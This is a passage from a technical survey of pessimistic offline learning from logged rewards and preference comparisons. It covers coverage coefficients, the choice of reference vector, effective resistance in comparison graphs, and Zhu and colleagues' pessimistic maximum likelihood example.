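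$$C^{\pi}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(x,y)} .$$

The coefficient $C^{\pi}$ equals 1 if $\pi$ itself produced the log, and it is infinite if $\pi$ can give a response that the log could never contain. Single-policy coverage means $C^{\pi^{\dagger}}$ is moderate for the comparator $\pi^{\dagger}$. All-policy coverage means $\max_{\pi}C^{\pi}$ is moderate over every policy the learner might output.

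In the example, the good response makes up 10,000 of the 10,040 records, so the policy that always gives it has a coefficient of 1.004. A policy that always gives one of the poor responses has a coefficient of 5,020. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the pessimistic learner's suboptimality is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi^{\dagger}}/N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. The greedy learner's bound replaces $C^{\pi^{\dagger}}$ with the largest coefficient. The bounds are therefore 0.01 for the pessimistic learner and 0.71 for the greedy learner.

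All-policy coverage is infeasible for language models unless features or some other structure link the responses. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) describe a process that branches into $m$ options at each of $H$ steps. The largest coverage coefficient for this process is at least $m^H$, however the data are collected. Text generation has this form, so for answers of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 32,000, the coefficient would be about $10^{450}$.

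Single-policy coverage need not hold for the best policy, because the learner can be compared with any covered policy. Jiang and Xie show that the learner's suboptimality against a policy is at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates that policy's value.

Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, extend the same contrast to goals beyond the average reward, such as the average over the worst outcomes. They show that pessimism again needs coverage of the optimal policy only, and that its suboptimality still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Their method requires the probability with which the logging policy chose each response, which a developer can compute if it still has the model that wrote the responses.

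### Logs produced by a nearly optimal policy

Rashidinejad and colleagues also showed that, with one context and $C^{\pi^{\dagger}}\ge 2$ for the best policy, no learner can beat pessimism by more than a logarithmic factor. If the coefficient is below 2, the best response makes up more than half of the logged responses. A learner designed for this case could ignore the rewards and copy the most frequent response, and its expected suboptimality would shrink exponentially with the size of the log. No setting of $\delta$ makes the lower-bound rule optimal in both cases.

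This changes as soon as there are two or more contexts. Copying the most frequent response can then fail in a fraction $C^{\pi^{\dagger}}-1$ of contexts, however large the log. The lower-bound rule has a suboptimality of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^{\pi^{\dagger}}-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}$$

up to constants and logarithms, where $S$ is the number of contexts, and no method can improve on this by more than such factors. The second term comes from contexts in which the best response never appears. When the optimal policy produced the log, the first term vanishes and pessimism does as well as imitation, without the learner having to know where the log came from. The formula treats each context separately, however, so it says nothing about language models, where $S$ is about as large as $N$.

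### The case that greedy and optimistic rules are just as good

Xiao and colleagues challenged the claim that pessimism is the optimal choice. They studied rules that pick the response with the highest value of

$$\hat r(y)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N(y)}} .$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a much better worst case over all possible rewards, with the frequency of each response held fixed. Every rule in the family is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided $\alpha$ is no larger than a confidence interval requires.

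This is because the worst case depends on the response with the fewest records. If it appears $n_{\min}$ times, every rule has a suboptimality of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ for some set of rewards, because the log has too few records of that response to determine whether it is the best. In the example, one of the responses logged twice might have a true mean of 1. The pessimistic learner would still choose the 0.7 response and lose 0.3, while greedy and optimistic learners would have a chance of choosing the better one.

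Xiao and colleagues also proved that for any rule, there is a problem on which some other minimax-optimal rule has a suboptimality smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses two responses whose rewards differ by at least 0.5. On such problems, the greedy rule's expected loss shrinks exponentially as $n_{\min}$ grows. With 100 records of each response it is below one in a million, so the factor compares two negligible losses.

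The three rules show important differences when the log covers some responses well and others hardly at all. Pessimism does well if at least one good response has many records. Optimism does well if all the responses worse than some good one have many records, so that the learner can rule them out. The greedy rule's guarantee requires both conditions. Xiao and colleagues calculated that if a random $m$ of the $k$ responses have many records, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism with probability at least $1-1/\binom{k}{m}$, which is 50% for one out of two responses but over 99% for five out of ten. Guarantees can differ from actual performance, but pessimism also performed best of the three rules in their simulations, on a share of problems that quickly approached 100% as $k$ grew.

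They then proposed a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides a rule's suboptimality by the error in estimating the best response's reward when that response is known in advance. A rule therefore scores well if it loses little whenever the log contains good information about the best response. For pessimism, the ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the log's size, but for greedy and optimistic rules it can exceed any constant multiple of that square root. In the example, the log determines the good response's reward to within about 0.005, yet the greedy policy loses 0.34 on average.

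Rashidinejad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by restricting the set of problems instead of reweighting it. They consider the worst case only among problems where the best response makes up at least a fraction $1/C$ of the log, and let the frequencies of all the other responses vary. This excludes the problems on which pessimism does badly, where the best response is rare, and keeps those on which the greedy policy does badly. The two papers appeared within weeks of each other and neither discusses the other, but their results are compatible. Pessimism is the better rule if the log contains plenty of evidence about a good policy, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it will.

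This assumption is plausible for a developer whose log comes from a reasonably good language model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lower-bound rule as effectively trusting the preference of the dataset, because it penalizes frequent responses only slightly. If the model that produced the log gave mostly mediocre answers, a pessimistic learner may well keep giving them.

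### Other ways to be careful

A learner with reliable prior knowledge may not need a penalty. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), a greedy policy outperformed a pessimistic one when performance was averaged over many simulated problems drawn from a known prior. This makes sense because a Bayesian estimate already pulls poorly tested responses toward the prior mean, but it depends on the prior being right. If the prior treats every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a response with two logged rewards of 1 has an estimated reward of 0.75, and the greedy policy in the example would still choose it over the 0.7 response. If the prior is centred on 0.3 and worth ten records, the estimate is 0.42, which is too low for the policy to prefer it to the 0.7 response.

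Jiang and Xie point out that maximizing the guaranteed reward also differs from minimizing the worst-case regret. Suppose one response has a reward of exactly 0.5, and another could have any reward from 0 to 1. A pessimistic learner picks the first, which may be 0.5 worse than the second. Flipping a coin would lower the guaranteed expected reward to 0.25, but the expected loss relative to the better response would be at most 0.25.

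Both approaches, like pessimism, need a sound measure of uncertainty. Jiang and Xie note that error bars for every response are hard to obtain outside the linear case, and that the common shortcut of applying the linear penalty to a neural network's last layer invalidates the guarantee. With comparison data, a response that appears often may also still have an uncertain reward relative to the alternatives that matter.

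## What a comparison log must cover (2023)

A log of numerical rewards covers a response well if the response appears in it often, but this is not enough for a log of comparisons. If raters compared the long answer about Ramaphosa with the bare name 10,000 times, the log would determine the gap between the two rewards to within about 0.05. But comparisons can't determine a constant added to both rewards, so they give no lower bound on the value of always giving the long answer. They only bound how much better that policy is than always giving the bare name.

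A pessimistic learner therefore has to measure every policy relative to a reference. Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector of features. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues subtract the expected reward of a reference distribution over responses. They explain that a confidence set built from comparisons captures uncertainty about the difference between two rewards, but not about a single reward. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts a baseline for the same reason. Coverage then depends on both the policy and the reference.

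### The linear coefficient

Let $\phi_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\phi(x,y)]$ be the average features of a policy's responses. With a linear reward, the policy's value is $\theta^{*\top}\phi_\pi$, and its value relative to a reference vector $v$ is $\theta^{*\top}(\phi_\pi-v)$. The vector $v$ can be the features of one response or the average features of a reference policy. Writing $M=\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I$ for the regularized covariance matrix of feature differences, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error in the estimated relative value:

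$$\big|(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}(\phi_\pi-v)\big|\ \le\ \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{M}\;\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}} .$$

The first factor is the estimation error, which is the same for every policy and shrinks as the log grows. The second, the *linear coefficient*, depends on which pairs raters compared but not on which responses won. It is large when the policy differs from the reference in a direction in which the logged pairs rarely differ. When $v=0$, it takes the standard form for numerical rewards.

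Zhu and colleagues show why $v=0$ can be a bad choice. In their example there is one context and two responses, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every logged comparison is between these two, so every feature difference is $(0,1)$, up to its sign. For $\lambda=0.01$,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $v=0$, the coefficient of the first response is $\sqrt{1/0.01+1/1.01}\approx 10.0$. With $v=(1,0)$, the features of the second response, it is $\sqrt{1/1.01}\approx 1.0$, because subtracting $v$ removes the first feature. That feature has the same value for both responses, so its weight adds the same amount to both rewards and no comparison can reveal the weight.

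Changing $\lambda$ does not help. The bound on the estimation error contains the term $\lambda B^2$ under a square root, where $B$ is the largest allowed length of $\theta^*$, and the coefficient with $v=0$ is always more than $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The product of the bound and the coefficient therefore exceeds $B$ up to a constant, however many comparisons the log contains. With $v=(1,0)$, the learner can let $\lambda$ go to zero, and the error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

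When each response has its own feature, the square of the linear coefficient between two responses is $n$ times their *effective resistance* in an electrical network. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the comparison graph as such a network, in which each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between two items. The effective resistance between two items is the resistance of the whole network measured between them. Repeated comparisons of one pair act in parallel and lower the resistance, while resistances along a path add up.

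The log has 999 comparisons of the long answer with the bare name, and one of the bare name with "Jacob Zuma". The resistance is 0.001 ohms between the long answer and the bare name, and 1.001 ohms between the long answer and "Jacob Zuma". The corresponding coefficients are about 1.0 and 31.6.

Han and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards and a large, well-connected graph of $d$ items, the error in every estimated gap is at most of order

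$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log d}+\frac{(\log d)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two items and $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $n\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$. Multiplying the two factors in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives $\sqrt{R_{ij}\,d}$ instead. The resistance is therefore the right measure of how hard a pair is to compare, but the general bound is too large by a factor of about 12 for 1,000 items, if the second term is small.

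### Groups that raters never compared

A good reference vector solves the problem only if comparisons link the responses. Suppose one context has four responses, $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$, each with its own feature. Half of the comparisons are between $A_1$ and $A_2$ and the other half are between $B_1$ and $B_2$, so the comparison graph is disconnected.

| Reference vector | Coefficient of $A_1$ | Coefficient of $B_1$ |
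|---|---|---|
| Features of $A_2$ | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| Features of $B_2$ | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Average of all four | 5.0 | 5.0 |

These values are for $\lambda=0.01$. At $\lambda=0.0001$, the entries of 10 become 100 and the entries of 5 become 50, while those of 1.4 barely change. No other vector would do better for both groups. By the triangle inequality, the coefficients of $A_1$ and $B_1$ must add up to at least

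$$\|\phi(A_1)-\phi(B_1)\|_{M^{-1}}\approx 10.0,$$

which does not involve $v$. At least one of them is therefore 5 or more, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. A learner that measures from $A_2$ can find the better of the two $A$ responses, but it cannot find out whether $B_1$ beats both.

This could happen if a developer merged two logs for the same prompts, one comparing only answers from an old model and the other only answers from a new model. Features common to both groups could still let the learner compare answers across them. For instance, if reward depended only on length and accuracy, the learner could estimate both weights from comparisons within each group and apply them across groups.

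Missing comparisons between different contexts do no harm, because a policy never has to choose between, say, an answer about South Africa and one about cooking. For each context, the reference only needs to include responses that comparisons link to the policy's own.

### A coefficient for any class of rewards

Neural reward models are not linear in fixed features. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient for any class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions. Their definition covers comparisons of whole sequences of decisions, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write it for prompts and responses. Let $\Delta_r(x,y,y')=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ be the reward gap under $r$, $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ the distribution of logged contexts and pairs, and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference distribution. The coefficient of the comparator policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ is

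$$C(\mathcal R,\pi^{\dagger},\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi^{\dagger},\;y'\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y')\sim\mu_{\mathcal D}}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which a candidate reward $r$ underestimates the comparator's advantage over the reference. It is signed because only underestimates can lead a pessimistic learner to reject a good comparator. The denominator is the typical error of $r$ on the logged pairs, which is the only error we can measure from the comparisons. A coefficient of 3 means a reward with a typical error of 0.1 on the logged pairs can undervalue the comparator by at most 0.3. The coefficient is infinite if some $r$ has no error on the logged pairs but undervalues the comparator.

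The coefficient has three useful properties.

*It is at most the square root of a density ratio.* Suppose that the two responses in each pair come independently from $\mu_0(\cdot\mid x)$ and $\mu_1(\cdot\mid x)$, that contexts come from $\rho$, and that the reference is $\mu_1$. Let $g=\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r$, and let $C_{\mathrm{dr}}$ be the largest value of $\pi^{\dagger}(y\mid x)/\mu_0(y\mid x)$. Then

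$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\dagger},\mu_1}[g]\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\dagger},\mu_1}[g^2]}\ =\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0,\mu_1}\!\left[\frac{\pi^{\dagger}(y\mid x)}{\mu_0(y\mid x)}\,g^2\right]}\ \le\ \sqrt{C_{\mathrm{dr}}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0,\mu_1}[g^2]} .$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second reweights the average. Dividing by the last square root gives $C\le\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{dr}}}$. Suppose the comparator draws 16 answers from the model that produced the log and returns the best one. It can return a given answer only if that answer is among the 16 draws, and the probability of that is at most 16 times the answer's probability in a single draw. The density ratio is therefore at most 16, and the coefficient is at most 4.

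The ratio can be far smaller when the rewards have structure. For a linear class, the numerator is $(\theta^*-\theta)^{\top}(\phi_{\pi^{\dagger}}-v)$, where $v$ is the average feature vector of the reference, and the denominator is $\|\theta^*-\theta\|_{\Sigma}$, where $\Sigma$ is the expected value of $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is at most the linear coefficient computed with $\Sigma$.

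Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, the responses in a logged pair typically differ by 1 in that feature, and the comparator's responses average 2 more than the reference's. The coefficient is then at most 2, even if none of the comparator's responses appear in the log and the density ratio is infinite. But a small coefficient for the one-feature class guarantees nothing if realizability fails because the true reward also depends on something else.

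*The coefficient is zero when the comparator and the reference coincide.* If $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution in every context, the average of $\Delta_r$ is zero for every reward function, and so is the numerator. Zhan and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over to numerical rewards. Even a policy that produced the log then has a coefficient of 1, because its value is still uncertain.

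### Choosing the reference

The third property gives the pessimistic learner a safety guarantee. The reference's value relative to itself is zero under every reward function, so its lower bound is also zero. The learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound, so that bound is at least zero. If the confidence set contains the true reward, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the logged responses as the reference, so that the learner does at least as well as those responses.

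The guarantee is worth little if the reference is poor. Consider again the log with 999 comparisons of the long answer and the bare name, and suppose that "Jacob Zuma" lost its only comparison, against the bare name. One loss rules out little. If "Jacob Zuma" had a reward 2.9 above that of the bare name, it would still lose about 5% of the time. Taking 5% as the cutoff gives roughly these lower bounds:

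| Response | Relative to the bare name | Relative to "Jacob Zuma" |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Bare name | 0 | −2.9 |
| "Jacob Zuma" | no lower bound | 0 |

The learner picks the long answer when the reference is the bare name. When the reference is "Jacob Zuma", it picks "Jacob Zuma", even though that is the worst response and lost its only logged comparison. The guarantee still holds because the learned policy is no worse than always answering "Jacob Zuma".

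Subtracting a constant vector $v$ does not change a greedy learner's policy, because $v$ shifts all estimated values equally. Zhu and colleagues' remark that the induced policy stays the same does not hold in general for a pessimistic learner, because $v$ also changes the penalty, by a different amount for each policy. As a rule of thumb, they use the most common feature vector in the log, which here is the bare name, since it appears in all 1,000 comparisons. For language models, where hardly any response repeats, the average features of the logged responses are a natural substitute. The learner need not know the reference distribution exactly. According to Zhan and colleagues, averaging over logged responses instead adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$ for a log of $N$ comparisons.

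Liu and colleagues require only that the log covers the reference, and in their experiments the reference is the distribution of preferred responses. This choice raises the reward the learner is guaranteed to reach. If every pair consists of the long answer and the bare name, the average logged response has a reward of 1.5, but the average winner has a reward of 1.73. The choice weakens coverage only slightly. If both responses in a pair come independently from the same model, a response's share of the winners is at most twice its share of the model's output, because it can win only when it is one of the two. By the same argument as for the first property, the coefficient is then at most $\sqrt{2C_{\mathrm{dr}}}$ rather than $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{dr}}}$.

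### Common responses in rare pairs

The density-ratio bound assumed that the two responses in a pair are independent. If they are not, a log can contain every response equally often and still have very poor coverage. In the example with groups $A$ and $B$, each of the four responses makes up a quarter of the logged responses, so the density ratio of any policy is at most 4. Yet the coefficient of $B_1$ relative to $A_2$ is infinite, because no pair contains both an $A$ and a $B$. If the developer had drawn both members of each pair independently from the four responses, every response would still appear equally often, but the coefficient between any two would be 2. The two logs would be equally informative if they recorded numerical scores instead of comparisons.

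For comparisons in general, the relevant ratio is therefore over pairs:

$$C(\mathcal R,\pi^{\dagger},\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \le\ \sqrt{\max_{x,y,y'}\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi^{\dagger}(y\mid x)\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}{\mu_{\mathcal D}(x,y,y')}} .$$

Liu and colleagues state this bound without the square root. Their version is correct but weaker, because the largest ratio is never below 1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also defines coverage for a pair of policies.

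Even independent pairs can be less informative than scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one context and two responses, where a single feature equals 1 for the first response and 2 for the second. Suppose the second response makes up 1% of the log. Each numerical score for the common response helps to estimate the feature's weight, and therefore the rare response's reward, so the rare response's coefficient is about 2.0. Comparing the common response with itself gives no information about the weight, and only about 2% of independently drawn pairs contain both responses, so the coefficient of the rare response relative to the common one is 7.1.

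Differences also have an advantage, because anything that shifts all the scores for a prompt equally cancels out. Lee and colleagues tested this with answers from a small Llama model to 1,000 prompts, scored by three reward models. They fitted linear predictors either to the scores or to the differences between scores for the same prompt. With 64 or more scored answers per training prompt, the predictors fitted to differences chose better answers on new prompts. With 512, these predictors lost 10% to 24% less reward relative to the best answers than those fitted to scores, depending on the reward model. However, differences between numerical scores contain more information than a record of which answer won.

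### Coverage in real preference datasets

Nobody can compute the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues exactly for a real log, because it depends on the true reward. Pukdee and colleagues use a related quantity, the *connectivity degree*, which does not depend on the true reward. It is the smallest ratio, over every two reward functions in a class, of their squared disagreement on logged pairs to their disagreement on a chosen test distribution. A low value means two reward functions can nearly agree on the log and still differ substantially on the test distribution. For separate items, the connectivity degree is equivalent to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, and for linear rewards it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

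Four linear reward models were trained, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All four were then tested on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, relabeled by a strong reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
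| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity also had the lowest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' focus on safety, which leaves them with few comparisons relevant to general instructions. But within the top two and within the bottom two, the dataset with higher connectivity had lower accuracy. SHP, for example, had the highest connectivity but lower accuracy than UltraFeedback, which the paper explains by SHP's smaller reward gaps. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and reward gaps. The connectivity degree is also a worst case over all reward functions in the class, so a low value can reflect a direction that makes no difference to the comparator policy. Pessimistic learning only requires the log to cover the directions that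 separate the comparator from the reference.

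## Pessimistic selection with a linear reward (January 2023)

The bound on the estimation error and the linear coefficient are enough to build a pessimistic learner for comparisons. Zhu and colleagues built one for linear rewards and called it pessimistic maximum likelihood. They also constructed an example in which it succeeds while the greedy policy fails no matter how many comparisons the log contains.

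### The algorithm

The learner starts with the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the matrix $M=\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I$ and a reference vector $v$. It then takes three steps.

*Confidence set.* With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within a distance $f$ of the true parameter. The learner keeps every parameter within that distance:

$$\Theta=\big\{\theta:\ \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{M}\le f\big\},\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

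This set is an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$. It extends $f/\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}$ in each direction along an axis where the average squared feature difference is $\mu$. It is therefore narrow in directions where the logged feature differences are large on average and long where they are small.

*Worst-case value.* For each policy, the learner finds the lowest value relative to the reference that any parameter in the set allows:

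$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\theta^{\top}(\phi_\pi-v)=\hat\theta^{\top}(\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}} .$$

The right-hand side is the estimated value minus a penalty, which is $f$ times the linear coefficient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no parameter in the ellipsoid can lower the estimate by more than the penalty, and the parameter

$$\theta=\hat\theta-f\,\frac{M^{-1}(\phi_\pi-v)}{\|\phi_\pi-v\|_{M^{-1}}}$$

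lowers it by exactly that much. The paper also requires $\theta$ to be no longer than $B$, which this formula ignores. Enforcing the limit could only raise the minimum, so the formula still gives a valid lower bound, though sometimes a needlessly low one.

*Maximization.* The learner returns the policy with the highest $\hat J(\pi)$. A greedy learner would maximize only the first term, ignoring the penalty. Since the penalty doesn't depend on which responses were preferred, a developer could compute it before collecting any labels.

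### The guarantee

Theorem 3.2 states that, for any $\lambda>0$ and any $v$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\|\phi_{\pi^{\dagger}}-v\|_{M^{-1}},$$

where the constant $C$ may be twice as large as the one in $f$. The proof uses the same three-term decomposition as for logged rewards, with every value measured relative to $v$. As before, only the error on the comparator can be positive, as long as the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$. The true parameter and the worst-case parameter are each within $f$ of $\hat\theta$, so they are within $2f$ of each other, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives the result.

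The bound therefore needs only single-policy coverage. Among problems with the same coefficient, no method has a better worst case by more than a constant factor.

### Four responses and one misleading comparison

The example has one context and four responses, which the paper calls actions. Each response has two features, and the true parameter is $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1)$. (The paper adds a third feature that is zero for every response, so that the parameters can sum to zero.) The log contains $n$ comparisons.

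| Response | Features | True reward | Logged comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(1,1)$ | −0.9 | $n-1$, all against $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | $(1,0)$ | −1 | $n-1$ against $a_1$, one against $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 | one, against $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | $(0,1)$ | 0.1 | none |

The best response, $a_4$, never appears in the log. The learner can still learn about it, because $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ only in the second feature, just as $a_1$ differs from $a_2$. This inference relies on the reward being linear. If the second feature mattered only in combination with the first, the log would contain no evidence about $a_4$.

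The only evidence about the first feature is a single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Although $a_3$ is better by 1, the rater prefers $a_2$ with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx 0.27$. When this happens, the likelihood keeps rising with $\theta_1$, so the estimate goes as high as the limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$ allows. The paper sets $B=2$, which for large $n$ gives $\hat\theta_1\approx 1.36$ instead of the true value of −1.

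Whenever $\hat\theta_1$ is positive, $a_1$ has a higher estimated reward than $a_4$, and $a_2$ has a higher one than $a_3$. The greedy policy therefore picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and has a suboptimality of 1.0 or 1.1. Comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$ more often improves the estimate of $\theta_2$ but gives no information about $\theta_1$, so the greedy policy's expected suboptimality stays near 0.27 as $n$ grows.

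Now suppose the pessimistic learner uses $a_3$ as its reference, so that $v=(0,0)$. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\begin{pmatrix}1/n&0\\0&(n-1)/n\end{pmatrix}.$$

It is invertible, so $\lambda$ can be zero. Write $f=\kappa/\sqrt n$, where $\kappa=C\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}/\gamma$ does not depend on $n$. If the rater preferred $a_2$ to $a_3$, then for large $n$ the learner has roughly these values:

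| Response | Estimated reward | Linear coefficient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1.46 | $\sqrt{n+n/(n-1)}$ | $\kappa$ |
| $a_2$ | 1.36 | $\sqrt n$ | $\kappa$ |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0.10 | $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ | $\kappa/\sqrt{n-1}$ |

(The paper gives the coefficient of $a_4$ without the square root, which makes no difference for large $n$.) For $a_1$ and $a_2$, the $\sqrt n$ in the coefficient cancels the $\sqrt n$ in $f$. Their penalty stays the same however many comparisons the log contains, because only one of them gives information about the first feature. The penalty for $a_4$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

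With the paper's constants, $\kappa$ is far larger than 1.46, so the lower bounds of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are negative. The learner picks $a_3$, which has a suboptimality of 0.1, until the penalty for $a_4$ falls below $a_4$'s estimated reward. It then picks $a_4$. By Theorem 3.9, for every $n>1$, the greedy policy has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1, while the pessimistic policy has a suboptimality of at most $C\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

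### How much the example depends on its details

The theorem covers every $n>1$, but its proof assumes that $n$ exceeds 500 to show that, with probability at least one half, $a_2$ wins more than 45% of its comparisons with $a_1$. The greedy policy fails whenever $\hat\theta_1$ is positive, which is a much weaker condition. After a misleading comparison, $\hat\theta_1$ can be negative only if $a_1$ wins more than 80% of the time, in which case the length limit rules out a positive $\hat\theta_1$. The chance that $a_1$ wins this often is never more than about 2%. The greedy policy's expected suboptimality is therefore at least 0.26 for every $n>1$, so the theorem also holds for small logs.

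The failure depends on one pair staying rare. The log has one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ whether $n$ is 10 or 10 million, so that pair's share of the log falls as $1/n$. If its share were fixed at 1%, a log of 2,000 comparisons would contain 20 of that pair, and the chance that $a_2$ won at least half of them would be about 2%. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) make the same point about a similar three-response example in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. For any fixed mix of comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true reward, and the greedy policy's suboptimality goes to zero.

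They defend the shrinking share as a model of logs in which the number of comparisons is similar to the number of parameters and the comparisons cover some directions much better than others. This seems reasonable for language models, where a larger log also contains more responses that raters saw only once.

Fitting the data less closely does not always help. The 2024 paper shows that if every response has its own parameter, stopping after one gradient step ranks responses by wins minus losses, so a response with a single win ranks far below one with hundreds. In the example with four responses, however, the first step already makes $\hat\theta_1$ slightly positive, so the greedy policy still picks $a_1$ or $a_2$. Shrinking the estimate toward zero fails for the same reason.

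One weakness of the pessimistic learner is that its theoretical penalty is very large. With $\delta=0.05$, $C=1$ and the paper's values of $d=3$, $B=2$ and $L=\sqrt2$, $\kappa$ is about 706, and the learner would need about 50 million comparisons to prefer $a_4$ to $a_3$. Much of this requirement comes from $\gamma$, which allows for reward gaps of up to 5.7. No gap between a logged pair can exceed 1.63 in this example, and using that figure reduces the requirement to about 32,000. An exact 95% lower bound on $\theta_2$ would be above zero half the time with about 1,100 comparisons. With a log of moderate size, the learner would therefore choose the reference response. The resulting loss is only 0.1 here, but it would be larger if the reference were worse.

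The choice of reference is a more serious problem. The proof uses $a_3$, which appears in only one comparison, but the paper's rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the log, which is $a_2$, since it appears in every comparison. With $a_2$ as the reference, the penalties for $a_3$ and $a_4$ stay near $\kappa$ as $n$ grows, and those for $a_1$ and $a_2$ are small or zero. The learner then picks $a_2$, and eventually $a_1$, whichever way the rater judged $a_2$ against $a_3$. Its loss is always at least 1, while the greedy policy's expected loss is about 0.27. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.2, because the coefficient of $a_4$ relative to $a_2$ grows like $\sqrt n$. But it means pessimism succeeds here only if the developer already has a reason to use $a_3$ as the reference.

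### The simulations

Zhu and colleagues simulated this example for $n$ from 10 to 500, with 100 repetitions at each size. As $n$ grew, the estimation error of maximum likelihood shrank and the pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell toward zero, but the greedy policy stayed poor. About 27 of every 100 runs should contain the misleading comparison, which is enough to show the difference between the two policies. A pessimistic learner using the theorem's constants would have kept choosing $a_3$, with a constant suboptimality of 0.1, so the falling curve suggests that the simulation used a much smaller penalty.

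In the 2024 paper, however, pessimistic maximum likelihood also suffered from overoptimization with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 responses, though the experiment used only one random seed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards had no limit. Without one, the estimated reward for a response that won its only comparison can exceed any finite penalty. Their penalty also had no reference vector, so every response's penalty included the same large uncertainty about the constant that comparisons cannot determine. When $\lambda$ is small, this makes the penalties nearly equal, and subtracting them hardly changes the ranking.

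### Penalizing average features or single responses

With many contexts, the algorithm computes one penalty from the policy's average features. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from each response's reward, as Jin and colleagues did for numerical rewards. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed both for comparisons, with a KL penalty included in the objective:

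$$\underbrace{f\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]-v\big\|_{M^{-1}}}_{\text{penalty on average features}}\ \le\ \underbrace{f\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big\|\phi(x,y)-v\big\|_{M^{-1}}}_{\text{average penalty on responses}} .$$

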